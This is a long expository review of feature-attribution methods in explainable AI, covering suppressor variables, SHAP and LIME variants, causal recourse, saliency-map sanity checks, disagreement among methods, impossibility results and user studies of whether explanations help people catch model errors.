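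She could also make the opposite mistake of believing in a link. Haufe and colleagues worry that this mistake could reinforce itself, because the correction is stable and the method will keep highlighting age. A similar problem could arise with brain recordings. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a sensor over a healthy region to cancel noise. A saliency map might mark both regions. The 2014 paper pointed out that this matters a great deal to a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue, but much less to the designer of a brain-computer interface for paralysed patients, who mainly needs an accurate signal.

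An auditor looking for discrimination faces a different problem. A timed hiring test might lower the score of anyone who takes it in a second language by ten points, whatever their ability. If ability is the same on average in both groups, the best model adds the ten points back, which makes its output independent of language background. An attribution method will still show that language background affects the model's output. If the auditor then has the feature deleted, the model will underrate second-language candidates by ten points. The attribution correctly showed that the model used the feature, but the auditor also needed to know that the model used it to correct for the test's language penalty.

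A bank might assess loan applicants using their account balance and this month's bonus. It cares about regular saving, so its model subtracts the bonus from the balance. If the bank explained a refusal with the nearest counterfactual, it would tell the applicant that she needed a higher balance and a smaller bonus. But turning down £500 of her bonus would also lower her balance by £500, so the model's output wouldn't change. Counterfactual methods usually change features as if each could vary independently.

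Developers looking for shortcuts can go wrong in the same way. A well-known use of saliency maps is to detect when an image classifier relies on a watermark. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a watermark could get a high score just because the model is cancelling it out, in which case the model isn't using it as a shortcut.

### The reply that attributions describe the model

Defenders of LIME and SHAP have a good answer to much of this, which is that these methods explain the model, and the model does use X₂. Changing the value of X₂ changes the output, so a method that gave X₂ a score of zero would hide part of how the model works.

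In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) develop a version of this reply for Shapley values. They distinguish two ways of leaving a feature out. The interventional method fills in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, while the observational method averages only over values that tend to occur with the known ones. They call the first true to the model and the second true to the data, and argue that the choice depends on the application.

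Interventional and observational values differ for a linear model trained to predict deaths within five years from health survey data on 25,535 people. The model leaves out body mass index, so interventional values give it a score of zero. Observational values still give it some importance because it is correlated with features the model does use, such as waist circumference.

To test the two versions on loans, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and measured how fast the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with interventional values, but this result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to the average changes the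 prediction by that same amount. The test shows that the values describe the model accurately, but not that an applicant could make the changes or that changing one feature would leave the others unchanged.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), a critique from feminist epistemology, raises the related objection that being true to the model in this way means looking at it apart from the setting in which people use it, which makes its effects on populations harder to see.

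In their other test, which concerned biology, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. But they got a similar benefit by using interventional values with a model that shares weight among correlated genes, and this took seconds rather than six hours.

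So attributions can be true to the data when that is the goal. This doesn't help with suppressors. In the table, the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gives X₂ the larger score. Martin and Haufe explain why with a made-up example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

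Suppose a patient has a reading of 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the expected reading is about 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one, so diabetes is nearly certain. After 110 grams, the expected readings are 129 and 169, so diabetes is very unlikely. Because a bigger breakfast accounts for more of the reading, observational Shapley values count it as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for a doctor interpreting a particular reading, but absurd as a claim about how breakfast affects people.

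Their remedy, cc-Shapley, examines how one feature relates to the target while treating the others as though an experimenter had set them. Setting a patient's glucose by injection would reveal nothing about breakfast, so breakfast gets zero importance and glucose keeps its own. The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and data alone usually can't supply one. With images, it isn't even clear what the variables would be, because a given pixel may show a different thing in each image.

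The dispute over the two versions continues. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy". It also names the papers behind each version, and puts several on the opposite side from Chen and colleagues.

How good the reply is depends on what users are told to do with the scores. A description of the model is right for a developer who wants to drop unused features. But in the flu example, the doctor is supposed to compare the highlighted symptoms with her medical knowledge, which is about patients, and the comparison only works if the scores are also about patients. Someone who defends LIME as a description of the model can't recommend it for this check without telling the doctor that a correct model may highlight features unrelated to the disease. The doctor can't tell from the scores which features those are, because if the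 features were independent, the same weights would mean that X₂, with its weight of −0.71, was evidence against the target.

### Would a readable model help?

If post-hoc explanations are easy to misread, one option is to do without them. In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed that people stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The appeal is that people can read such a model directly, without a substitute to explain it.

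*DNAMite* (2024), a paper on predicting survival times, makes the case for generalised additive models. These have the form

f(X) = β₀ + f₁(X₁) + … + fₚ(Xₚ)

where each function depends on one feature and may be any curve. One plot per feature therefore describes the whole model, with nothing left out.

Haufe and colleagues reply that the classifier in their example is already as readable as a model can be. It has only two weights, both visible, yet readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the one on X₂. They add that sparse models have the same problem, since a feature they keep may still be a suppressor. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the point to generalised additive models, where a suppressor can have its own curve.

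The two sides are partly talking about different things. Rudin's proposal deals with faithfulness, because −0.71 is the model's actual weight. It doesn't settle what can be inferred from that weight about patients or borrowers, and Haufe and colleagues are right that this takes knowledge of the data. They concede that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, which could be a large practical advantage. A hospital can ask an expert about the role of each of six features, which it could hardly do for six thousand.

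They also doubt the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that DARPA assumed, arguing that simple models are not as easy to interpret as people think. This argument may go too far, because a network that cancels hundreds of nuisances in nonlinear ways is still much harder to understand than a single subtraction, even if both can mislead.

### From information needs to benchmarks

Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, Haufe and colleagues blame the habit of developing methods before defining objectives. If nobody says beforehand what the right answer would be, the algorithm ends up defining the problem that it solves. They propose six steps in a different order:

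1. Find out what information the people concerned need, for instance through interviews, questionnaires and panels.
2. Turn those needs into formal problems and requirements.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on benchmarks with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness and the fit with how people think.

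People may need to know very different things about the same model. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. A doctor may want to know whether a prediction depends on features without biological relevance, and a developer may want to know which features the model could do without. According to Haufe and colleagues, no single explanation can answer all three questions. Most feature attribution methods address the developer's question.

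**Causal recourse.** Their main example of a formalised problem is work by Karimi and colleagues on advice for people whom a model has turned down. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable in terms of its causes and some noise. The problem is then to find the cheapest set of actions that would change the decision, once their consequences have passed through the equations:

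minimise cost(A) subject to f(x after A) reaching the threshold for approval

This fixes the mistake about the bonus. In one of the equations, the balance includes the bonus, so turning down £500 lowers both. The output doesn't change, so the method rules out that option. An ordinary counterfactual explanation misses this because it changes the two numbers separately. If the features are independent, the two approaches give the same result.

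Stating the problem formally also revealed how hard it is. Karimi and colleagues proved that guaranteed recourse generally requires perfect knowledge of the equations, which nobody can recover from observational data alone. They then developed methods that work with partial knowledge. A bank without any causal knowledge therefore can't know that its advice to applicants will work, however good its algorithm is.

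**Pattern.** The last row of the table comes from a method introduced in the 2014 paper, which replaces a linear model's weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output. A weight is the number the model multiplies a feature by, while the covariance shows whether the feature rises and falls with the prediction. In the example, the output is proportional to Z + H₁ − kH₂, so its covariance with X₂ is proportional to cs₁s₂ − ks₂². This is zero because k = cs₁/s₂. The covariance of X₂ with the noise in X₁ cancels its covariance with the term the model subtracts.

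This proof covers a linear model, and most models that need explaining aren't linear. Clark and colleagues' PatternGAM extends the idea to generalised additive models, and Gjølbye and colleagues' PatternLocal extends it to black boxes. PatternLocal first fits a simple linear model around one case, as LIME does. It then takes real training examples near that case and measures how each feature varies with the simple model's output, giving closer examples more weight. The scores still describe the black box, because they use an approximation of its output instead of the true labels, but they also reflect how the features vary together.

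Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on a problem with two hidden signals, where the label depends on whether the signals have the same sign. Noise contaminates the first two features, and the third contains only the noise. LIME and SHAP gave the third feature substantial importance, and PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal's answer is the desired one, but the statistical association property can't justify it, because each of the three features is independent of the label when considered alone, including the two that carry the signals. Researchers who build on the property already rely on a broader idea of importance than the one it defines.

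**Benchmarks with known answers.** The larger tests use synthetic images. In the XAI-TRIS benchmark, each image contains shapes like Tetris pieces on a noisy background, and the classifier has to use the shapes to sort the images into two classes. The researcher drew the shapes, so she knows which pixels carry information. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such tests, explains how suppressors arise. If the researcher smooths the noise, a background pixel becomes correlated with the noise on a nearby shape, and the classifier can use that pixel to remove noise from the shape. She can measure what share of a saliency map's importance falls outside the shapes.

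PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the harder versions. When the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was smooth, it still beat the other XAI methods, but it did no better than two simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse. An edge detector marks sharp lines in a picture without using the model. It can score well here because the correct answer has sharp edges. Edge detectors failed in the examples that Gjølbye and colleagues show from another benchmark, which uses brain scans with artificial lesions whose edges are less clear.

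This is a problem with the benchmark as much as with PatternLocal. An edge detector can't explain a model it has no access to, so a high score doesn't prove that a map explains anything. The comparison was also easier than real use, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings to match the known answers on a separate set of images. A hospital with real scans has no known answers to tune on. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near each case, preferably with the same body part in the same place, and Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating its maps as suggestive.

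### Who checks that the definition fits the need?

In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) recommends defining explanations as statistical quantities, such as the expected change in a model's output when somebody perturbs a feature. Such a definition is precise, though not necessarily useful. With it, researchers could prove that an estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, put a confidence interval around it, and test their methods in simulations. Ghidini writes that they would then not need human studies to check whether an estimate is correct.

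Importance by shuffling fits this description. In the example, shuffling X₂ lowers accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and a researcher could estimate that drop as precisely as she liked. The number would be useful to the developer, but even a very precise estimate would not tell the doctor whether the feature is linked to the disease. Ghidini acknowledges this gap, leaving the purpose of explanations as an open problem and accepting that tests of usefulness may need to involve people.

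Haufe and colleagues also recognize that no proof can show that a formal definition matches what somebody wanted. They suggest that researchers and the people concerned write the definitions together, in teams from several disciplines and professions that aim for consensus. This should catch crude mismatches, but it is less likely to catch needs that people can't articulate or conflicts between panel members.

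The formal definition of recourse can obscure a conflict between the people involved. It defines the problem as finding the easiest way to change the decision. In the bank example, the applicant might borrow from a relative to raise her balance for a week, which would get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it. She may be content with that, but the bank will not be. Finding the easiest way to improve her chance of repaying is a different problem with different answers. Agreeing that she should get "actionable advice" would not settle which problem to solve.

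Haufe and colleagues are wary of relying on human judgment to validate explanations, because experts can reject a correct explanation that reveals something new, and experiments on AI advice often find that explanations don't improve people's decisions. These are good reasons not to let users decide whether X₂ matters, but weaker reasons for leaving them out of the final test. The six steps begin with asking people what they need, but none requires checking afterwards that the explanation met that need. A hospital could check this using models whose suppressors are known in advance, by comparing how often doctors reject a good model when shown SHAP scores with how often they reject it when shown Pattern scores.

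## Several explanations of one prediction: when methods and tests disagree

Researchers can try to rule out methods that could not be right, even without a definition of a correct explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning.

### The randomisation test

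For an image classifier, the test goes like this:

1. Draw a saliency map for a picture, say of a bird.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Carry on layer by layer towards the input, until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare each map with the original, by eye and with several measures of similarity.

By the end the network is guessing, so a developer can't debug it with a map that still looks the same.

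The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. This gives crisp pictures, but they barely changed however much of the network was randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, also failed. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had a mixed result. The outline of the bird survived several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once.

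In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they had memorised shuffled training labels. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model. They were still convincing, probably because most of the sharp edges in a photograph of a bird are part of the bird.

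Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the tasks were partly to blame. When a picture contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and the digit is also the right thing to highlight. They designed tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from what would be highlighted for a random network. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

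So Guided Backpropagation's maps do sometimes depend on the model, at least judging by the examples that Yona and Greenfeld show. But a developer using it on ordinary photographs could still get much the same map from a working network and a scrambled one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with using the test to rank methods. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more, and a map of pure noise changes completely every time. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of why they score well. Also, if the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever happens in the layers above. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized.

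Binder and colleagues also ran a removal test, covering parts of each image with a blurred copy and checking whether the network's output changed most when the highest-scoring parts were covered. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did far better than the gradient and integrated gradients, nearly reversing the earlier ranking. Adebayo and colleagues had offered their test as a way to reject a method for a particular task, and it still works for that, but passing it was never strong evidence in a method's favour.

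### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since LIME and SHAP use different units. They were concerned when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed on the direction of a feature's effect. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

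Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. Suppose one method's top three features for a refused applicant are missed payments, income and debt, and another's are income, missed payments and account age. Feature agreement is two thirds, but rank agreement is zero. Other measures also require the direction of each feature's effect to match, or compare the order of all the features.

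They applied six methods to models trained on records of criminal defendants and loans, on news articles, and on photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants by risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. On the news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of the image almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, were almost uncorrelated across pixels (0.001).

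Some of the higher figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The defendants' data have seven features, and the measures covered the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement couldn't fall below 0.6, and lists drawn at random would average 0.71.

To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and chose multiplying the gradient by the input in 7% of its disagreements. In a third of cases they cited the general merits of a method, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky for anyone looking for faults in a model, because a fault such as reliance on race may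 be something nobody expected.

The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no idea how to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is small, but choosing a method does not seem to have become simpler since, given that the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues includes 16 attribution techniques.

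### Where the disagreement comes from

Recent work has done more to explain the disagreement than to reduce it. Part of the explanation is that the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that on the defendants' data the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. In a model with the output 2X₁ + X₂, the gradient is 2 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, so X₁ ranks first. For a case with X₁ = 0.1 and X₂ = 3, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.2 and 3, so X₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature rose by one unit, while gradient times input measures how much each feature adds, starting from zero.

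*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between otherwise comparable methods to two choices: how to fill in absent features and how to treat interactions. It then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, reports that the settings of a single method can matter too. It also notes that methods that agree closely can still all be wrong. In the two-feature classifier, for instance, several methods gave importance to the suppressor variable.

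This warning also applies to attempts to remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models to make explanation methods agree, which lets a developer choose how much the methods disagree. Such a model might be easier to explain, but the agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are right, because the developer trained the model to produce it.

Explanations can vary with the model as well as the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. One feature out of three is a small difference, but it can change the result of a fairness audit. If sex is among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a model built from decision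 trees, an audit will flag only the first model. Both explanations may be correct, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. The reasons a bank gives a refused applicant therefore depend partly on which of several suitable models it happened to choose.

### One score, two opposite models

Sometimes methods agree on a number, but users can't answer their question with it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this can happen when the question is how a model would respond to a change in a feature. Their theorem covers a class of attribution methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

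A method is **complete** if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, which is a chosen set of reference inputs:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is **linear** in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

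Now take an applicant who earns £30,000, and a baseline of two people who earn £20,000 and £40,000. Here are two models that use only income to estimate the chance of repayment:

| Income | £20,000 | £25,000 | £30,000 | £35,000 | £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 30% |

Both models give her 40% and average 50% over the baseline. Any complete method must therefore give her income a score of −10 points in both. But an extra £5,000 would raise her estimate by 5 points under model A and lower it by 5 under model B. Someone who sees only the −10 can't tell which model produced it. If both models also added a separate term for missed payments, linearity would keep the income score at −10, so the problem would remain.

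The general proof works the same way. For any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both, because the model can be changed far from her until the average matches the score. Suppose a user has a rule that turns scores into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". Bilodeau and colleagues consider the rule's chance of being right about the rising model it handles worst, and about the falling model it handles worst. They show that these two chances add up to at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The theorem assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to be changed in this way, as neural networks of moderate size are, and that the baseline reaches outside the applicant's neighbourhood.

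People do draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. But a model could give an applicant exactly the average estimate, so that her income gets a score of zero, even though any change in her income would change the estimate sharply.

The theorem's scope is limited. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. For a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer even when SHAP and integrated gradients may not. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores need not be complete. It is also compatible with the fact that SHAP divides up the gap between a prediction and the average.

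The result also concerns worst cases, and the methods might work better on real networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would increase the output. They also tested whether the methods could identify which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method did well on images, although each image test concerned a single pixel, which few users would ask about.

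### Asking the model instead

The constructive half of the paper is simpler and arguably more useful. Once somebody has specified the question, they can often answer it by running the model. The bank can change £30,000 to £35,000 on the application and run the model once more to see whether the estimate becomes 45% or 35%, which it could not learn by analysing the −10.

Questions about several features at once require more evaluations of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark might appear, and ask whether varying them by 5% ever shifts the model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, roughly 20,000 evaluations at random points would detect such a sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Their formula gives only five evaluations for one feature. The number grows exponentially with the number of features,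 so nobody could search a whole photograph this way, and more efficient search methods so far lack comparable guarantees.

Querying the model also answers only the question the bank asks. As in the earlier example of the bonus, changing one feature alone won't show what happens when others change with it, but the bank at least knows which question it has answered.

### When tests of faithfulness conflict

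Faithfulness tests also conflict over which explanation is better. Two common tests start from a short list of features that an explanation names. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the researcher deletes those features, and a bigger fall is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when she keeps only those features, and a smaller fall is better.

Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score if she has missed payments, heavy debts or both, and 1 point for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 5. An explanation that names only her missed payments does badly on comprehensiveness, because the score stays at 5 when they are removed, since her debts still trigger the 4 points. It does well on sufficiency, because missed payments alone give a score of 4. If the explanation names only her short history, the score falls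 by 1 point when that factor is removed and by 4 when it is the only one kept, so the two tests rank the explanations in opposite orders.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can happen between these two tests, and between either of them and a third, which checks whether the scores predict changes in the output. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form to show the choices in each: which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The choice of altered inputs alone can change a ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that how deletion and insertion tests rank attribution methods is highly sensitive to what replaces the missing pixels.

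Shanklin and colleagues argue against treating these disagreements as measurement error and looking for the most accurate test. A list of features is ambiguous, since "missed payments" could mean that the model needed them to reach its decision or that they would have been enough. Until someone specifies which is meant, there is no definite claim to test for accuracy, and that choice should depend on how the explanation will be used.

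They apply this to American credit law, which requires lenders to tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting her credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice would. If the lender had recorded her credit use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

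Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve fails for the applicant with missed payments and heavy debts. Correcting either alone achieves nothing, so the lender's notice might mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the purpose of the law doesn't supply a complete rule here, but it gives clearer guidance on the reference profile. The notice should explain why she was refused rather than approved, which favours comparing her with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, though their own illustration used a much stronger profile.

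### What the pluralist reply asks of authors

Defenders of the current variety of methods can reply that different methods answer different legitimate questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out a version of this in a survey of 105 works. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. (They also cite Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is about something else. SHAP and integrated gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity, and the result limits what a user can infer from their scores.)

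The reply is right about the gradient and gradient times input, which correctly measure different things. It is a much weaker defence of papers that don't say what their method measures. Sarpong and Commey accept this and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions. Users of SHAP would have to state what it means for a feature to be absent and which cases the average covers. Users of integrated gradients would have to state the starting point and the path, users of LIME which altered copies count as nearby, and users of layer-wise relevance propagation what quantity the method conserves as it passes scores back.

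In the earlier SHAP example, a full report to the refused applicant might be that her missed payments account for 17.5 of the 30 points she fell short, when she is compared with the average applicant and the result is averaged over both orders of adding the features. This is precise, but it probably doesn't include anything she wanted to know.

Reporting the assumptions is therefore only part of what pluralism requires. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) complain in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that authors rarely state which conclusions a reader can draw from an explanation and under what assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues want authors to justify each choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation. To meet both demands, an author would name a question that someone has, show that the method answers it, and warn readers that it doesn't answer related questions,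 such as whether a higher income would help.

Free choice of method is also a problem when the people involved want different things. Shanklin and colleagues note that ambiguity in legal settings can let providers pick explanations that are hard to contest. A lender that runs five methods on a refusal could send out whichever result looks most innocent and truthfully say that the method is recognised. This would be much harder if the lender had to commit to the question it wanted the explanation to answer before computing any scores.

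## House prices, data scientists and clinicians: do people catch a model's errors?

A user deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know whether it is wrong in this particular case. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by showing people how a model works and seeing who notices when it makes a mistake. Three research groups have done this, with lay people, data scientists and hospital clinicians, and their results are mostly discouraging.

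### A price formula that likes bathrooms too much

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and the same estimate from the model, but the model was presented differently. Some people had a model that used two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others had one that used all eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, which included $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others had a black box with the coefficients hidden.

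The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group of about 250 who worked without a model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones. Before giving their own estimate for each new apartment, people with a model predicted the model's estimate and then saw it. This let the researchers separate three abilities that are easy to group together as understanding a model.

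Transparency helped people predict the model's output, as long as the model was simple. Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model made smaller prediction errors than everyone else. The difference, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so staying close to its estimates made theirs more accurate. But people who saw the simple formula stayed no closer than people with the eight-feature black box. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Participants did much better with any of the models than with none, though they would have done better still by copying the model's estimate.

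Transparency made people worse at correcting a gross error. The model's formula adds value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the estimate. Participants who had a model priced the apartment too high compared with those who had none, and those who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than those who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The gap rose to about 0.34 in a second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, closer to what most Americans pay. Results for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were less clear. People who saw the coefficients didn't stay significantly closer to the model's estimate, but their own estimates were further from the actual price.

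### Was it information overload?

The same display helped with the first task and hurt with the last, and these results are compatible. A visible formula lets people calculate the model's price, but for the three-bathroom apartment that price is wrong. To catch the mistake, they have to look at the apartment itself and question its unusual layout.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two mechanisms. One was information overload, because a screen full of numbers may distract people from odd facts about the case. The other was anchoring, because people who could see the formula had just worked out the model's inflated price and had that figure in front of them when they gave their own. People with a black box had typically guessed that the model's price would be lower, because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

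In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw a model and then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the coefficients did not affect how well they corrected the model's errors. That fits both mechanisms, since people had already looked at each apartment on its own and had their first estimate as an anchor.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, tested overload more directly. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's output, so participants had no such guess to anchor on. Half the participants saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again did worse, by about 0.35 standard deviations, so anchoring on their own guess can't fully explain the effect. With the message, the gap disappeared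 for one of the two odd apartments. For the other, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap shrank by only about half, though it was no longer significant.

This is decent evidence that people overlooked the layout, but weaker evidence that overload was the reason, because the message would help anyone who had overlooked it, whatever the cause. Two coefficients are also not much to take in. People may instead have learned to price apartments as the model does, including its mistake about bathrooms. In a pilot study, people who had used the clear two-feature model made first guesses for new apartments that were closer to the model's estimates, before they had seen those estimates.

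Overload is more plausible for the clear eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, people who saw it did worst at predicting its output, strayed furthest from its estimates on ordinary apartments, and made the largest errors on price. (The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and hadn't predicted it.)

The researchers themselves did use the coefficients to find the flaw. They read the formula, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments accordingly. But they knew regression, had plenty of time and were looking for a weakness. Their experiments cover one model, one task and people with little at stake, so they don't show whether people who inspect models for a living would do better.

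### Faults planted in census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their work. They then built those problems into a dataset from the 1994 US census, which people use to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists each received the data, a trained model, an explanation tool with a tutorial, and a list of questions. Six had a generalised additive model, which they could read directly as one curve per feature. The other five had SHAP plots of a model built from many decision trees. Both models were about 90% accurate.

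| Problem | What the researchers did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Included "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate employers | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
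| Old data | Asked whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The last two rows make the participants look better at catching errors than they were, because people can doubt that a model trained on 1994 data still works without seeing a plot. The eleven participants had 44 chances between them to notice the four problems in the data themselves, and did so 11 times. Even that count is generous, because Kaur and colleagues asked questions that pointed to the affected features and gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

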